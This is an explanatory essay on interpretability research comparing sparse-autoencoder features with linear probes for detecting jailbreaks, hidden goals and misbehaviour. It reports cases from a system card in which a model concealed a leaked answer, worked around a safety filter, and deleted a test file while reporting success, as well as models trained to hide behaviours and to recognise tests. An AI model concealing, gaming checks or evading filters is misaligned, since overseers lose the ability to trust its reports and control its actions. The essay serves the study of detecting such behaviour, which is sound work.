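A linear probe puts a weight on every activation, so it can easily pick up spurious patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features should pick up fewer of them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore expected such probes to do better on unfamiliar data, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the test results in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025).

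They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise requests with a harmful purpose, including some with jailbreaks (additions meant to get past a model's refusal). They then tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks and new decoys, such as a request to repeat a harmful-looking text in capital letters. A plain linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the probe handled familiar data well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

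The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the AUROC by less than 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new data. So the approximation had lost some of the information that probes use to generalise.

This task could not have shown features beating a plain probe, because a score of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for harder conditions. They collected 113 datasets, on matters such as grammar and whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and gave the probes few examples, made one class rare, corrupted some labels, or changed the test data.

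To make the comparison fair, the researchers imagined someone who tries five standard methods and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. They then added probes built on features to the options and checked whether the final test score rose. With plentiful, balanced data, this person would have chosen a feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and ended up with a slightly lower average score. Adding feature probes also gave no average advantage when examples were scarce or one class was rare. Validation scores can mislead when labels are corrupted or the test data changes, so in those cases the researchers compared feature probes directly with plain ones and found that the features still didn't help.

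One of their examples shows how a feature that looks ideal can fail. The feature was active on mentions of living rooms, and by itself it detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature responded to the English phrase rather than the concept a person would expect from its description.

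Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for features in detecting biology-related misuse. Its method took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly read the last token. When they tried Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the share on which features beat plain probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also read the whole text, with a method suited to them, so much of the features' apparent benefit had come from comparison with weak baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months before.

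Apollo Research, too, found that linear probes detect deception better than features do. So the evidence fairly consistently supports training a plain probe when researchers can already describe a behaviour and collect examples of it.

The implications for the study of mechanisms in general are less clear. Google DeepMind's team considered several explanations for its result. One was that Gemma has no simple concept of harmful intent and the linear probe combines many other concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would make a poor detector. Another was that Gemma has the concept but current autoencoders learn it badly. The team couldn't tell which was right, and in hindsight it was no longer sure that an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe. These experiments also didn't test how much understanding a network's mechanisms would help detection, because a sparse autoencoder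 lists what a network represents without explaining how the network uses it.

### Faults that nobody was looking for

Features did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and similar differences before the comparison, and those corrections presumably helped the plain probe win.

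Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that was mostly active on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop. Another feature conflicted with some of the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and in those cases the feature was often correct. A vote by three language models on 1,000 of the sentences went against 25% of the labels.

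But the researchers could have found both faults without an autoencoder. They ran a plain probe over millions of tokens of ordinary text, looked at where it scored highest, and saw that it had learned punctuation too. A plain probe also flagged the mislabelled sentences. Features are mostly more convenient here, since somebody has already written their descriptions, but that convenience matters when nobody knows there is a fault to look for.

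### The auditing game

Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind of open-ended search in 2025. Samuel Marks and others trained a model to have a hidden goal, and researchers who didn't know the goal then tried to find it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team counts the extraction of a hidden goal among the real successes of autoencoders. But it also noted that the investigators in the game received a set of training documents, a small fraction of which were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a "fancy semantic search". An ordinary semantic search, which looks for documents by meaning and needs no access to the audited model's activations, was a good baseline. The game is therefore only weak evidence that learned features in particular are useful.

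Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a better test of individual tools. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing it. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses. In every condition it could chat with the model, and in most it also had one extra tool. These are some of its success rates:

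| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message, in many conversations | No | 53.2% |
| Write the opening words of many replies | No | 51.6% |
| Push the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The five other tools that use models' internals sometimes helped. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had only the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations, the average stayed at about 34%.

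The investigator was part of the problem. It failed to use informative output from some tools because it seldom called the tool, couldn't distinguish useful information from noise, or didn't use the evidence to make a guess. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same features, but it might also get more out of the other tools, so this doesn't obviously favour interpretability.

The results also depend on how the researchers built the models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with a planted gender or race bias in clinical tasks. Among the models with a gender bias, one interpretability tool revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of their original conversational quality (a correlation of −0.40). If that pattern holds more widely, the models that their makers have damaged most will be the easiest to audit with such tools, and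 a real developer's model would be harder to audit.

### What features revealed in Claude Mythos Preview

All of these models had deliberately planted faults. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes features that were active while the model misbehaved unprompted.

Anthropic used features to monitor the model's training. It periodically sampled transcripts, recorded the highest activation of each chosen feature, and flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. Staff then read the most worrying ones. One episode came up because a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system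 for its grading criteria.

The clearest examples of concealment come from earlier versions of the model. In one example, the model's instructions forbade it to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, it ran an overly broad search that revealed the answer. The model submitted the leaked figure without mentioning this, and widened the margin of error to make the result look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so. None of the worrying features had been active when it wrote the search, which suggests it found the answer by accident.

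Someone who read the model's written reasoning would have noticed this cover-up, since the phrase about the margin comes from there. The features added the evidence about the search. In another case, after a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission into a script, the model left a place for the user to add it later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, although nothing the model wrote referred to hiding or evading anything.

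Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the model getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. It had also used an activation verbalizer, a tool that turns activations into sentences, and the output suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. The difficulty that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raised about labels therefore remains even when nobody has labelled anything, because someone still has to decide whether a feature called "concealment" fits a concept of concealment.

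Experiments on another feature support the same point. The feature represented unsafe and risky code, and it was active when the model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. Moderately strengthening the feature made the model stop and refuse more often rather than search harder, apparently because the feature also represents such code as bad. High activation may therefore precede either a dangerous action or a refusal.

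These features revealed things that nobody had planned to look for, but only to a limited extent. Anthropic started from a list of concepts, including deception and awareness of being tested. It found the matching features by comparing examples with and without each concept, which is much the same work as training a probe. It then added features that its researchers happened to notice in transcripts. Some of these, such as one that Anthropic labelled "point of no return", seem like concepts few people would have listed beforehand.

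Evidence about the model's awareness of being tested came mainly from the verbalizer. After Anthropic removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, 7.6% of the model's turns in the remaining audits still showed signs that it thought it was in a test. In most of these turns, the model had written nothing about being tested. The rate in ordinary coding sessions inside the company was about 0.3%. Anthropic also built a probe for this awareness, but its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's.

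In one case, Anthropic told the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's sentences referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, and included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader. They suspected that their autoencoders were too small to have learned one. That is plausible, and it means that failing to find a feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the corresponding thought.

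### The pragmatic view

By then the disappointing comparisons had started an argument about strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, asked researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety and then a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. The team recommended trying the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the network's internals, and inventing new methods only when those fail. It blamed its slow progress in 2024 on measuring how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, because nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful.

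Its main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model recognised the tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't beat it. Nobody needed to understand much about the model for this to work. (Subtracting the direction might itself have made the model behave worse, if the direction was mixed up with other concepts. Google DeepMind's team thought this unlikely but worth checking.)

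This is a good example of partial understanding being useful, but a weaker example of research led by a proxy task. According to the same essay, the project began when someone wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but is wary of focusing on them earlier. Nanda's team accepts that following curiosity can work, but recommends doing so for no more than about two weeks before looking for a task that could show the researchers have found something. The team thinks looser rules can work for Lindsey's group because it has good taste and early access to new models.

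### The ambitious view

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding networks a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compared most current work to debugging a program by printing out a few values, which gives a little information but can be misleading. With a proper debugger, a programmer sees how many of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects understanding to help most when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour, as when people disagree about whether a model is scheming.

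He also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working on future models. Developers who rely on a probe because it has scored well so far may get no warning before it fails.

Gao denied that his programme lacks feedback. He proposed two kinds of test:

- Write an explanation of when each feature is active, predict its activity from the explanation alone, and put the predictions into the network in place of the real values. If the explanations are right, the network should work as well as before.
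- Identify the circuit, the small set of parts that supposedly produces a behaviour, and disrupt everything else. If the circuit is the whole story, the behaviour should survive.

Gao admitted that every existing method scores zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones. He cited progress on those. A well-known 2022 paper explained one simple behaviour of a small model using more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so by training new models designed to have few connections, and it hasn't yet shown that anyone can explain an existing model this way. Gao's next target was an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

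One critic replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even a single question requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If Gao would settle for good but uncertain arguments, perhaps like the heuristic arguments ARC is working on, the critic didn't see how the programme was more ambitious than the pragmatic one. A more sympathetic reader thought that pragmatic methods all have the same limit. They find a signal of bad behaviour and let developers select against it, which can favour models that hide the signal. Deeper understanding might help developers correct the cause instead.

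*the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that reviewers compare work on models' internals with methods that take less effort. Under that comparison, work survives if it beats the baseline, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. This is a fair description of the incentive, but for a developer choosing a detector, the comparison with those methods is the one that matters.

### What each side would accept as a test

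Nanda's team considers an interpretability method proven if it beats simple alternatives on a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. The team also accepts a correct prediction, such as that a particular change to the prompt will stop a model from deceiving. It gives much less weight to showing that a feature with a suggestive label affects the output. Gao would accept evidence that an explanation can replace part of the network without loss, even if the explanation has no practical use yet.

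Outsiders can apply both kinds of test, so neither programme has to drift as MIRI's did. But a method can pass one test and fail the other. A probe for harmful intent passes the pragmatic test with an AUROC of 0.999 without explaining anything. Gao's small circuits explain a good deal, but they don't yet detect anything that a developer worries about. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence about the other, and Gao isn't refuted because linear probes beat sparse autoencoders. However, his argument that understanding will last longer than probes is a prediction about future models, and he doesn't yet have a detector to test it with.

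The deleted test file is probably the closest thing so far to a case that would impress both sides. A tool that reads the model's internals detected a thought about the grader that appeared nowhere in the model's text. But Anthropic didn't test whether the thought affected what the model did, and *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that a verbalizer can report thoughts the model never had. Researchers could check by suppressing the thought just before the deletion and rerunning the model many times. If the model then deleted the file less often, they would have evidence that the thought helped cause the deletion, and they could train a probe that uses little compute to detect it.
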